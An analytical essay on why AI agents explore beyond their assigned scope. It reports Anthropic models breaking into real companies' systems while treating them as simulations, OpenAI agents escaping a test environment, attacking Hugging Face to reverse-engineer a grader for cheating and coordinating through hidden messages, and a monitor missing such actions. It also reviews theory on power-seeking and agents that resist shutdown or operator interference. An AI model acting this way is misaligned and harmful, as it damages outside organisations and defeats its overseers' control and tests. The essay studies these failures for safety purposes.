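In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had mostly written that everything they reached was part of a simulation, and the company accepted that they believed this. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now saw two faults in the models. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was *recklessness*,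 a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Mythos 5 was the worst case both of failing to recognise real systems and of going ahead despite signs that they were real. The researchers showed other copies of the model each tool result from its run, one at a time and out of context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems, but in its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly judged only about 1 per cent to be real. The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. With the added signs, it still went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns, much as it had without them. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet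 reliably stopped it from publishing the package as planned.

Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet. Several times it noted that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, although none of these steps was itself harmful. An agent that would do the same thing in both cases has no task-related reason to find out which is true. For an agent with a drive to learn, this would still have been a large open question, but Mythos 5 didn't pursue it for most of a run of nearly 1,900 actions.

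Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When researchers interrupted its run to ask whether the company was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time, but it also said 75 per cent of the time that it was authorised to be there. In reruns, it engaged with the company's site 69 per cent of the time. Adding a record that showed the company was a long-standing business barely changed this rate. A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23 per cent, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. A direct note from the operator stopped it completely. The model almost never raised the question of authorisation itself, though when pressed to say who had authorised the attack, it always answered that nobody had.

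Since all four runs mistook the same company for the target, random variation is unlikely to explain the mistake. The model was looking for another way to finish its exercise and assumed that anything it could reach was a permitted target.

### The model that checked

After losing its target, the internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real, which Mythos 5 had not done. This was instrumental exploration, because the answer affected which actions it would take next.

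The model wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet, took the neighbouring machines for other competitors' targets, and attacked them. Here too, the reasoning was biased. A separate copy of the model judged that 66 per cent of the evidence from the tests pointed to the real internet, compared with 31 per cent in the original run. Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped the attack.

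In its July account, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the model backed off, since it was the most recent of the three. Later reruns make this look more like luck. When restarted from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, about 43 per cent of runs would stop within 100 actions. But the chances may not be independent. A model that has found a justification for continuing may keep doing so, and some runs might then never stop.

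Whether the model stopped depended on whether it treated the company as real. It never stopped when the researchers substituted a fictitious company name, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

Another rerun gives the best evidence of motive in any of these incidents. The researchers changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In every run, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The internet was still as unexplored as before, so an agent exploring for its own sake would have had a reason to stay. The result fits the explanation that the model had been persisting in its task, and had looked elsewhere because it had no acceptable way to fail. When the researchers instead showed it unmistakable evidence that the internet was real, it left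 the real targets alone but always began searching for simulated ones.

The behaviour of the early version of Opus 4.6 supports the same conclusion. After breaking its own target, it tried eight times to give up, and it started exploring only after the first of those tries had failed.

Once an agent has started to persist, it also seems more likely to continue. When the research model was rerun from the point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it used the option to quit within ten turns in only 40 per cent of reruns. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time if a reminder of its scope came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier.

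Anthropic found no sign in any of the runs that a model had a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it was doing. The reruns are stronger evidence for this than the models' own statements, but they cannot rule out a motive that would have led to the same actions as the task. The researchers' attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence, mainly that Mythos 5 may have had doubts about the simulation without ever writing them down.

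Anthropic was also investigating its own models. It has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October, relies solely on a report Anthropic wrote in August, so it isn't an independent check on the incidents.

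### Replications

Seven runs say little about how often models behave this way, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one, a capture-the-flag exercise has a fault that leaves no solution within its stated scope. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. In another, the agent has an ordinary coding job that it can't finish without probing or breaking out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. These are the percentages of runs:

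| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in the coding job |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic stresses that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, at about 30 per cent, do far better in the exercise than Mythos 5, at about 80 per cent. It also warns against taking these rates at face value. The automated auditor that runs the scenario tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use. The two newer models also did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Such a model might behave better on the real internet, but it might also wrongly conclude that real surroundings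 are simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

In the exercise, the two newer models had lower rates of severe harm than Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, but higher rates than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doubts that the test can rank models this finely, but the figures do not show a steady decline, even if one model is treated as an exception.

The two scenarios also rank the models very differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox but did severe harm in a third of the exercises, while Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave most often and was among the less harmful models. What a model does outside its scope seems to depend a good deal on the kind of task, since a fixed tendency to go where it wasn't allowed would probably have produced more similar rankings.

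A training decision may explain part of the difference between Mythos 5 and the newer models. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on deliberately impossible tasks, rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It released another version, trained without these tasks and with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later comparison on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, a version trained with more such tasks averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

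The company has since expanded this training, added the incidents' conditions to its pre-release tests, and installed monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox. It also tested a separate monitor, which reviews records after a run, on the transcripts of the incidents. This monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the events as not real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

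### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 was much larger, and it adds evidence about what agents were trying to find out. Agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

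The agents had already found a general way to work out the answers to the test, but had wrongly concluded from the paper describing it that an automated grader would check their transcripts and reject any answer reached by an unintended route. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main reason for the attack was to learn how this grader worked. The attack was therefore instrumental exploration on a large scale, in the service of cheating. The agents recognised that it was out of scope, but joined because they thought it would help the cheating effort and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

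The agents involved seem to have been stuck on hard tasks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of these are probably impossible. They make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. If the agents had been exploring out of curiosity alone, those with solvable tasks should have turned up more often. But they may have had less opportunity, since an agent that finishes early has less time to look around, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets took part more often.

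Many of the agents wrote with great excitement when they discovered the messages, but text like this is weak evidence of a drive for information. They had also just found help with a task on which they were stuck. The experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task to collect information about the grader are more puzzling, because giving something up for information that is useless to one's own task is normally good evidence of such a drive.

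The results of such an experiment would be no use to the agent running it, because they would arrive only after it had submitted its answer and stopped running. One agent reasoned that it would never see the results and that taking part would be altruistic. Another prepared an experiment but dropped it, having estimated that the trick it meant to try would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, while the risk to its own task might be more than 20 per cent. We would expect an agent that values information for its use to make that kind of comparison. A good test for a drive to seek information for its own sake would therefore have to make the information useless to other agents too.

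OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment widely, found that it had more privileges than intended, used them to change the time and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model chiefly responsible for the attack. This is direct evidence that task reward can strengthen exploration, including unwanted exploration, when a task hides or lacks something the agent needs.

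A replication at Anthropic supports a link between training and such attacks. The researchers tested eight released Claude models, and none attacked a simulated Hugging Face. After they trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, it attacked the simulated site in 38 per cent of runs.

A habit of probing that training has reinforced could become an exploration drive if it persisted where probing brought no benefit. OpenAI's evidence doesn't settle whether the agents' habit persists in such cases, but the habit depends heavily on context. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into out-of-scope infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when they ran with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's commercial coding product. The company's other responses include stronger isolation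 for research systems, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and more alignment work during training.

### What would reveal a drive

Agents can do serious harm through unauthorised exploration even if they have no drive to explore. Persistence explains most of what the Claude models did, and persistence combined with a search for useful information explains most of what OpenAI's agents did. ROME's motive is unknown. The motive made no difference to the organisations whose systems the agents entered, but it matters to developers because it affects which safeguards work. The research model stopped when it had a way to give up, but that might do little to stop an agent that wanted to see what was there.

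Evidence that an agent exceeded its scope out of curiosity would have to come from runs where nothing had gone wrong with the task. Persistence would be a poor explanation if the agent kept probing after it had finished, or while it had a working solution and an easy way to stop. The evidence would be stronger if the agent spent steps it needed for the task on exploring, and preferred unfamiliar systems to ones it had already mapped. The pattern would also have to hold across different tasks and prompts, since a habit tied to one kind of broken exercise could produce the same behaviour in that exercise.

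Developers may already hold some of this evidence. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access when looking for further incidents. A similar search could compare how often agents look around outside their scope when the task is solvable and when it is impossible. A search for break-ins would probably miss the most informative cases, in which an agent completes its work, opens something unrelated and does no damage.

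## Whether curiosity leads to power-seeking

When an agent logs in to a restricted server, it gains information and control with the same command. Several researchers think this link is more general, and that a capable, curious agent would end up seeking *power*, meaning control over resources and options beyond what its designers intended. Others have hoped that curiosity would make a powerful AI safer. Which view is right depends largely on whether the agent seeks information for a task, information for its own sake, or control, because an argument about one kind of agent often fails for another.

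### Information as a means

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagines a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as it can against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and money for books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro had argued in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) that goal-seeking systems would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term *instrumental convergence* for the underlying thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

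Information is a natural candidate for such a goal. Omohundro expects agents to acquire it by trading, spying, breaking in or using better sensors. He also predicts an "exploration drive", but this is instrumental exploration, since the agent searches new places only to claim their resources before anyone else does. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Information improves an agent's chances of reaching almost any goal.
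- A capable agent does what improves its chances.
- Some useful information lies where the agent is not allowed to go.
- So a capable agent will go there, unless something counts against it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the first premise precise. He describes a situation by the *lotteries* open to the agent, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. Free information never shrinks this set, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The information may enlarge the set by making new plans possible, such as taking one action if a test is positive and another if it is negative. This result is closely related to Good's theorem about free observations.

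Tarsney accepts that information is almost never free. Once it has a cost, the agent gives up some lotteries to gain others, and neither set contains the other. The agent then has to compare the benefit with the cost. Suppose that looking for information carries a probability p of a bad outcome, such as losing all chance of finishing the task. Let u₁ be the agent's expected payoff once it has the information, u₀ its payoff without the information, and u₋ its payoff in the bad outcome. The agent should look only if

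p < (u₁ − u₀) / (u₁ − u₋)

The perfect test in the earlier example raised the expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.8. If the bad outcome is worth 0, the agent should accept a risk of up to 25 per cent to run that test. If a test raises the payoff only to 0.62, the limit is about 3 per cent.

So the argument supports a limited appetite for information, but the limit can be very high. An agent stuck on its task already has a payoff close to u₋, so the fraction is close to 1 and almost any risk is worth taking. This fits the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents seem mostly to have been stuck on hard tasks. The calculation also leaves out harm to the owner of the information, unless the agent's goals give that harm some weight.

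Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this is where such arguments usually go wrong. He distinguishes three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as money or information, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

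Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Omohundro partly agrees. He says that agents act on these drives unless something explicitly contradicts them, but he and Thorstad disagree about how often that happens.

Thorstad expects language models to have enough moral understanding to restrain them. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a question is weak evidence of what an agent does during a long task. When researchers pressed Claude Opus 4.7 about its attack on a real company, it always said that nobody had authorised the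 attack, but it had almost never raised the question of authorisation while working.

However, the incidents support Thorstad on scale. Anthropic found no sign that its models sought access for anything beyond the exercise, and its research model quit as soon as it had an acceptable way to do so. An agent can therefore break into a system for information without seeking lasting control.

### The power-seeking theorems

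A number of researchers have tried to prove that agents would seek power whatever their goals. The best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which Thorstad explains in some detail. They define the power of a state as the average value an agent could obtain from it, taken over all the rewards the agent might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the agent can move from s to any of n places and stay there for good, and the reward of each place is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The formula then gives a power of n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 with one place to go, 0.67 with two and 0.75 with three.

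Turner and colleagues then ask how shuffling the rewards among the states changes which choice is best. For example, a patient agent might choose between shutting down for good and entering a room where it can settle in either of two places. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the shutdown state and the two places. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so entering the room is best in the other four. More generally, they prove that if one choice's options include a copy of another's, the first choice is optimal under at least as many shuffles as the second. They conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

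Thorstad replies that the theorems don't support this conjecture, because avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent that values its options might also have a reason to leave people alone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

His second objection is a thought experiment. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has two places to settle, the highest reward falls in Dreamland under 100 of every 102 shuffles. By the theorems' reasoning, most agents would go there and stay, which would be an easy fix. But if we think a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting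 states as much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict what agents do.

The example also shows that curiosity and seeking control can lead to different behavior. An agent rewarded for empowerment would also choose Dreamland, since 100 reachable states give it 6.64 bits of empowerment. An agent rewarded for information gain would get no reward for going once it knew what was there.

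Thorstad's last objection seems to me the most damaging in substance, because it concerns where goals come from. An agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to swap those numbers on paper doesn't make it a matter of luck that he isn't a robber. Likewise, training selects an agent's values, so we can infer little about how likely it is to have bad values from how many it could have had.

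This leaves open how well training selects goals. OpenAI found that a training task with a missing feature had rewarded an agent for probing its environment and using privileges it was not meant to have. So training may produce goals that are far from random but still differ from what the designers intended.

### A qualified defence

Tarsney replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. He tries to establish a modest claim without assuming, as Turner and colleagues do, that agents maximise a sum of rewards over time. He considers a *random agent*, one that maximises expected utility but whose goals come from a process that does not favour any outcome in advance. If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose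 it.

Survival comes out as a convergent goal, with a little idealisation, because a surviving agent could always do nothing and get the same result as a destroyed one. But real choices seldom compare so neatly, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will prefer. A small version of his example has four possible outcomes:

| | Rule out one outcome; the other three become equally likely | Raise one outcome to 1/2; the others get 1/6 each |
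|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome except one | 1 | 0.83 |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The figures are expected utilities, where a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0. An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Neither option is more powerful for every goal, so someone who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict its choice.

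The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of gaining *near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive whatever the agent's goals, unless its prospects are already very good or trying to gain it would badly set back those goals. Instrumental convergence may predict little in a world with many competing agents, where pursuing power is risky and none can get close to absolute power.

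Tarsney adds that one agent can have power, in his sense, without taking it from others. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to anyone who suggested a topping, they all have absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws, and he says it is unclear whether aligning them will prove hard. Thorstad does not deny that options are useful. The remaining dispute is about what training does to an agent's goals, an empirical question that neither the theorems nor the objections to them can settle.

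### Knowledge as the goal

An agent that values knowledge in itself may use resources to find an answer that serves no task, so the limit on what it would give up for information no longer applies in the same way. One might argue that such an agent would seek instruments, computing power and survival without limit. This follows only if there is always more to learn, those things help with learning it, and the agent values nothing else enough to hold it back.

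Theorists have studied such agents in an idealised form. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical agent, which considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans perfectly to maximise reward. No real computer could run it. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* replaces the reward with the goal of exploring the world as well as possible, so the agent needs no teacher to supply rewards.

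Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, define the agent's utility after a history h as

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the total probability that the agent initially gave to the worlds that still fit what it has seen. The agent does best by ruling out as many worlds as it can. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds. An experiment on which one world disagrees with the other three leaves an average weight of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. An experiment that splits them two against two always leaves 0.5, so the agent runs that one.

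Ring and Orseau gave this agent and three others access to a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. They then supposed that the environment could also alter the agent's code, so the agent could die.

| Agent | What it values | Use of the delusion box | When its code is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum | Acts like an agent whose only aim is to survive |
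| Goal-seeking | Observing that its goal is met | Fakes the observation if that is quicker | Depends on the goal; may first look for a safe place |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Makes its observations predictable | Resembles a survival agent, but has blinded itself |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible worlds | Does not use it constantly | Tries to survive, but must also keep exploring |

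The reinforcement learning agent starts to use the box once it assigns a high enough probability to the box existing. That threshold is at most 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the agent's average reward without the box, or two thirds when r̄ is 0.5. The knowledge-seeking agent has much less use for the box because it learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself.

Ring and Orseau see this as an advantage of the agent and suggest that it may be the most suitable design for a generally intelligent machine. The result is both good and bad for safety. An agent that can satisfy itself with fake rewards may still defend the machine that supplies them, but it has no other interest in the outside world. Fake rewards can't satisfy a knowledge-seeking agent, and Ring and Orseau describe it as interested in every part of its environment, which includes people and their computers.

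Their argument about survival is fairly convincing. The agent must remain intact to choose informative actions, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its code. It still differs from a survival agent, because staying intact has no value to it in itself. Similarly, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al.) shows that a later design avoids inescapable traps. Permanent shutdown would presumably be one, since the agent could learn nothing afterwards.

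These results give much less support to the claim about computing power. Ring and Orseau's agent runs on an infinitely fast machine outside its world, so more computing power would be useless to it. A real agent would plausibly want more, but that claim needs a different argument.

The definition of knowledge also matters. The 2011 agent measures its success by how improbable its observations were, which works when every possible world is deterministic. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of simulations of such agents, the programmer placed a source of random noise next to the starting point of a grid. Two agents of this type stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly. An agent that sought information gain, like the one Orseau et al. describe, ignored it. Noise would easily distract the first kind of agent from seeking power, but only because that agent fails at learning.

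### Curiosity that fades

Whether an agent always has more to learn depends on which hypotheses it considers possible. If it starts with a million equally likely hypotheses, it can expect to gain at most about 20 bits of information about which is true, no matter how many instruments it builds. An agent that considers every computable world may have no such limit.

A ceiling alone isn't enough to stop the agent. As with the coin of unknown bias, the expected gain from each new observation may shrink without ever reaching zero. If observing has no downside, the agent has no reason to stop, and it might seek a second instrument to check the first. Shrinking gains limit the agent only when something else outweighs them.

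Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, builds such a counterweight into the agent's objective. The agent earns learning progress and pays for the observations, actions, computation and memory it uses:

total = Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (learning progress − costs)

Csaky expects curiosity to push agents to expand. If poor sensors hold back an agent's learning, it should improve them, and if a lack of computing power does, it should get more. He predicts that this continues until further expansion costs more than it is worth. So far this is a research proposal without experimental results. As an illustration, suppose the first extra server brings 8 bits of learning and the next four bring 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The agent stops at three servers if each costs the equivalent of 1.5 bits, and at five if the price falls to 0.4.

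The agent in this example seeks resources only up to a point, which depends entirely on the penalty for using them. If a designer penalizes the agent for its own computation but forgets to penalize computation on other people's machines, the agent has a reason to use those machines. Csaky's penalties cover the agent's use of resources, but not the harm it does to others.

A short horizon also gives a curious agent less reason to seek power. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking (2015)* defines knowledge-seeking agents with a finite lifetime. These agents count only the information they receive before a set step, so an agent with ten steps left has no reason to start building an observatory that takes a hundred steps to finish.

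But loss of interest in one subject is a poor safeguard, because the agent may turn to another. Csaky points out that an agent can be curious only about what it can sense, model or affect, so new abilities raise new questions. On this account, an agent that has exhausted its surroundings would be most interested in removing its own limitations. An agent whose curiosity only moves between subjects therefore still has an incentive to expand its abilities. The argument that curiosity leads to power-seeking does not apply if the agent's curiosity declines overall and the agent treats the harm it may do as a reason not to explore.

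### Whether seeking empowerment is seeking power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make the bolder claim that an ideal agent seeks control for its own sake, even when control does not increase its reward. If they are right, power-seeking would not depend on the agent's goals.

Their agent is a version of *Self-AIXI*, which avoids AIXI's exhaustive planning by predicting its own future behaviour. It keeps a mixture of policies, ζ, and learns to bring this mixture closer to the optimal policy, π*. The argument goes as follows:

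- The agent's objective contains a penalty for the divergence between π* and ζ.
- The same divergence appears in the formula for *variational empowerment*, an estimate of empowerment that a learning agent can calculate.
- As the agent learns, the divergence falls to zero.
- So variational empowerment reaches its maximum, and the agent has become one that maximises empowerment.

The formula in the second step is, in simplified form,

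variational empowerment = I − D

I is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the future, and D is the total divergence. D is never negative, so the estimate is at most I, and it equals I when D is zero.

But a falling D improves only the estimate. It does nothing to raise I, which depends on the agent's situation. Take the corner and the open part of the grid described earlier, with a horizon of two steps, and suppose the divergence starts at 1 bit:

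| Position | Estimate when D = 1 | Estimate when D = 0 | True empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits |
| In the open | 2.70 bits | 3.70 bits | 3.70 bits |

If an agent stays in the corner and learns, its empowerment estimate rises from 1.58 to 2.58 bits. The agent has maximised the estimate for that position but has gained no control. To show that the agent seeks empowerment, Hayashi and Takahashi would need evidence that it leaves the corner.

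Nothing in the agent's rule for choosing actions makes it do so. The rule is to pick the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) − λ ln [π*(a) / ζ(a)]

where Q is the expected reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The mutual information I does not appear. Hayashi and Takahashi also state in their appendix that the extra term leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the most rewarding place is the corner, the trained agent goes to the corner. It will seek control when control leads to reward, which is ordinary instrumental convergence.

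Another problem is that the derivation of I sets the action probabilities to those of the optimal policy instead of taking the maximum, so I is closer to that policy's effective empowerment than to empowerment itself. Hayashi and Takahashi also treat predicting the next action from the past as if it were inferring the action from its result, which is what empowerment depends on.

Their informal example has an agent choose between two regions with equal short-term reward, one of which offers more control. They are right that an agent that seeks empowerment prefers that region, but this assumes what they set out to derive. They also describe empowerment maximisation as a form of curiosity, but the example of the room with the 16-way dial showed that this equates the two too quickly.

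Hayashi and Takahashi warn that even an AI scientist that pursued truth out of pure curiosity could come to seek power. That may be true for the reasons that apply to knowledge-seeking agents, but their derivation doesn't show it.

A simpler argument works for agents that designers deliberately reward for high empowerment. Once shut down, such an agent has only one possible future, so its empowerment is 0 bits. Human oversight can also lower its score. If an operator reverses one in ten of its commands at random, a two-way switch gives the agent 0.53 bits of control instead of 1. The agent would score higher if it could stop the operator from interfering. Whether this makes the agent dangerous depends on what else is available to it. It might settle for a large board of useless switches, but the reward gives it no reason to prefer the board to a power grid of the same size.

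### The "maximally curious" AI

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed curiosity as a safeguard. He suggested that a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming a morality into the AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

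This works only if developers can give an AI this goal, the AI finds people more interesting than anything it could make from the same resources, and it studies them in a way that leaves them free and well. Scott Alexander disputes each premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that their research usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as informative as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might learn what it wanted to know and move on, as scientists who had built colonies of contented rats went back to other experiments. Or it might scan everyone and study simulations that take fewer resources.

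*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a web supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that cared about truth above all else would find a better use for the resources people need, because happy, healthy and free people are not an especially efficient way to produce truths.

Alexander also doubts that developers could create the kind of curiosity they intend. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that explored lost cities and distant moons might have learned to want complete knowledge of the solar system, which it could achieve by emptying the solar system so that nothing was left to learn. A forum post, *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, argues that maximal curiosity is about as hard to instil as good values, and would not protect people even if developers achieved it.

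One of Alexander's worries is that a curious AI might replace people with random noise because noise is more complex. This worry applies only to some definitions of curiosity, but the choice of definition creates a dilemma for Musk's proposal. Rewarding surprise may keep an agent interested in people indefinitely, but it will also keep the agent interested in static. An agent rewarded for information gain ignores static but loses interest in people once it understands them.

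The best answer on Musk's behalf is that people may never become fully predictable. They keep producing new ideas, art and institutions, and there may be no quicker way to find out what a civilisation will do than to let it carry on. An accurate simulation would need much of the information the AI was trying to get, and interference could spoil what it wanted to observe. Humanity would also be impossible to replace, so an AI that did not know what questions it would have in a thousand years would have a reason to keep humanity as a source of answers, especially if it had plenty of other matter to work with.

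This is a decent argument against destroying humanity but a much weaker one for treating people well, because a captive or carefully managed population could also produce surprises, and some informative experiments are cruel. The argument also depends on the AI already having ample resources elsewhere. As long as it has only the Earth, keeping people in comfort may take more of its resources than anything else.

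Alexander shares Musk's unease about building one group's morality into an AI, and he thinks that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal, so long as it is not the whole plan. But he argues for starting with an obedient AI, because people can tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop if the results are bad. If they start with an AI that is only curious, they may not be able to stop it.

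### Agents without a fixed goal

Most of these arguments describe an agent with a single fixed goal. A language model agent usually gets its goal from a prompt, and the next prompt may contain a different one. Thorstad notes that it is not obvious that artificial agents will optimise goals in the sense these arguments require. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain their goals will stay the same.

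The argument that information is useful as a means carries over best, because it requires only that the agent has a current task. An agent with no lasting goals may still break into a server if the answer it needs is there. The idea that the agent will go on accumulating information and access does not carry over. If its interest ends with the task, it has no reason to keep the access afterwards, although an agent with a lasting memory might keep it anyway.

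The power-seeking theorems carry over less directly, since they concern policies that are optimal for a given reward. But their definition of power suits an agent without a fixed goal. Turner and colleagues define power as what a position is worth to an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. Suppose a long-running agent has to choose its position before it receives its next task. In the earlier example, a position with three places to go is worth 0.75 on average, and one with a single place is worth 0.5. If training rewards such an agent for its results over many tasks, it may learn to keep tools and permissions in case they become useful. That would depend on the training, and an agent that starts every task afresh would gain nothing from the habit.

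Knowledge-seeking and empowerment-seeking agents need no task, so changing the prompt would not remove their reasons to explore or gain control. But the arguments about them apply only to agents that have a drive to learn or gain control. The experiments on language model agents without a task found little sign of such a drive, and a curious-sounding persona is not evidence of an unlimited wish to learn.

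A system may also be able to have knowledge without a drive to seek it. *The Scientist AI*, a proposal published by LawZero, describes a system designed to be highly intelligent but unable to hold or pursue goals of its own. A main part of the design is a training process that gives the system no feedback about the later consequences of its output, so that training can't reward it for influencing the world. The arguments about curiosity and power would then barely apply to the model itself. They could apply again if someone put the model in a harness that used its predictions to pick the most informative action, because the model and the harness together would be an agent that acts to learn.

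## How exploration can be limited

The risks of an agent's actions add up, whatever leads it to explore. Suppose an agent has 100 untried actions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Any one of them might be a reasonable risk, but an agent that tries them all has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of avoiding disaster. With 300 such actions, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

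Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that an agent guaranteed to learn the best behaviour in any environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated if its environment is dangerous.

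### Trying everything

The theorem is about agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, which means that as the agent's history h grows,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

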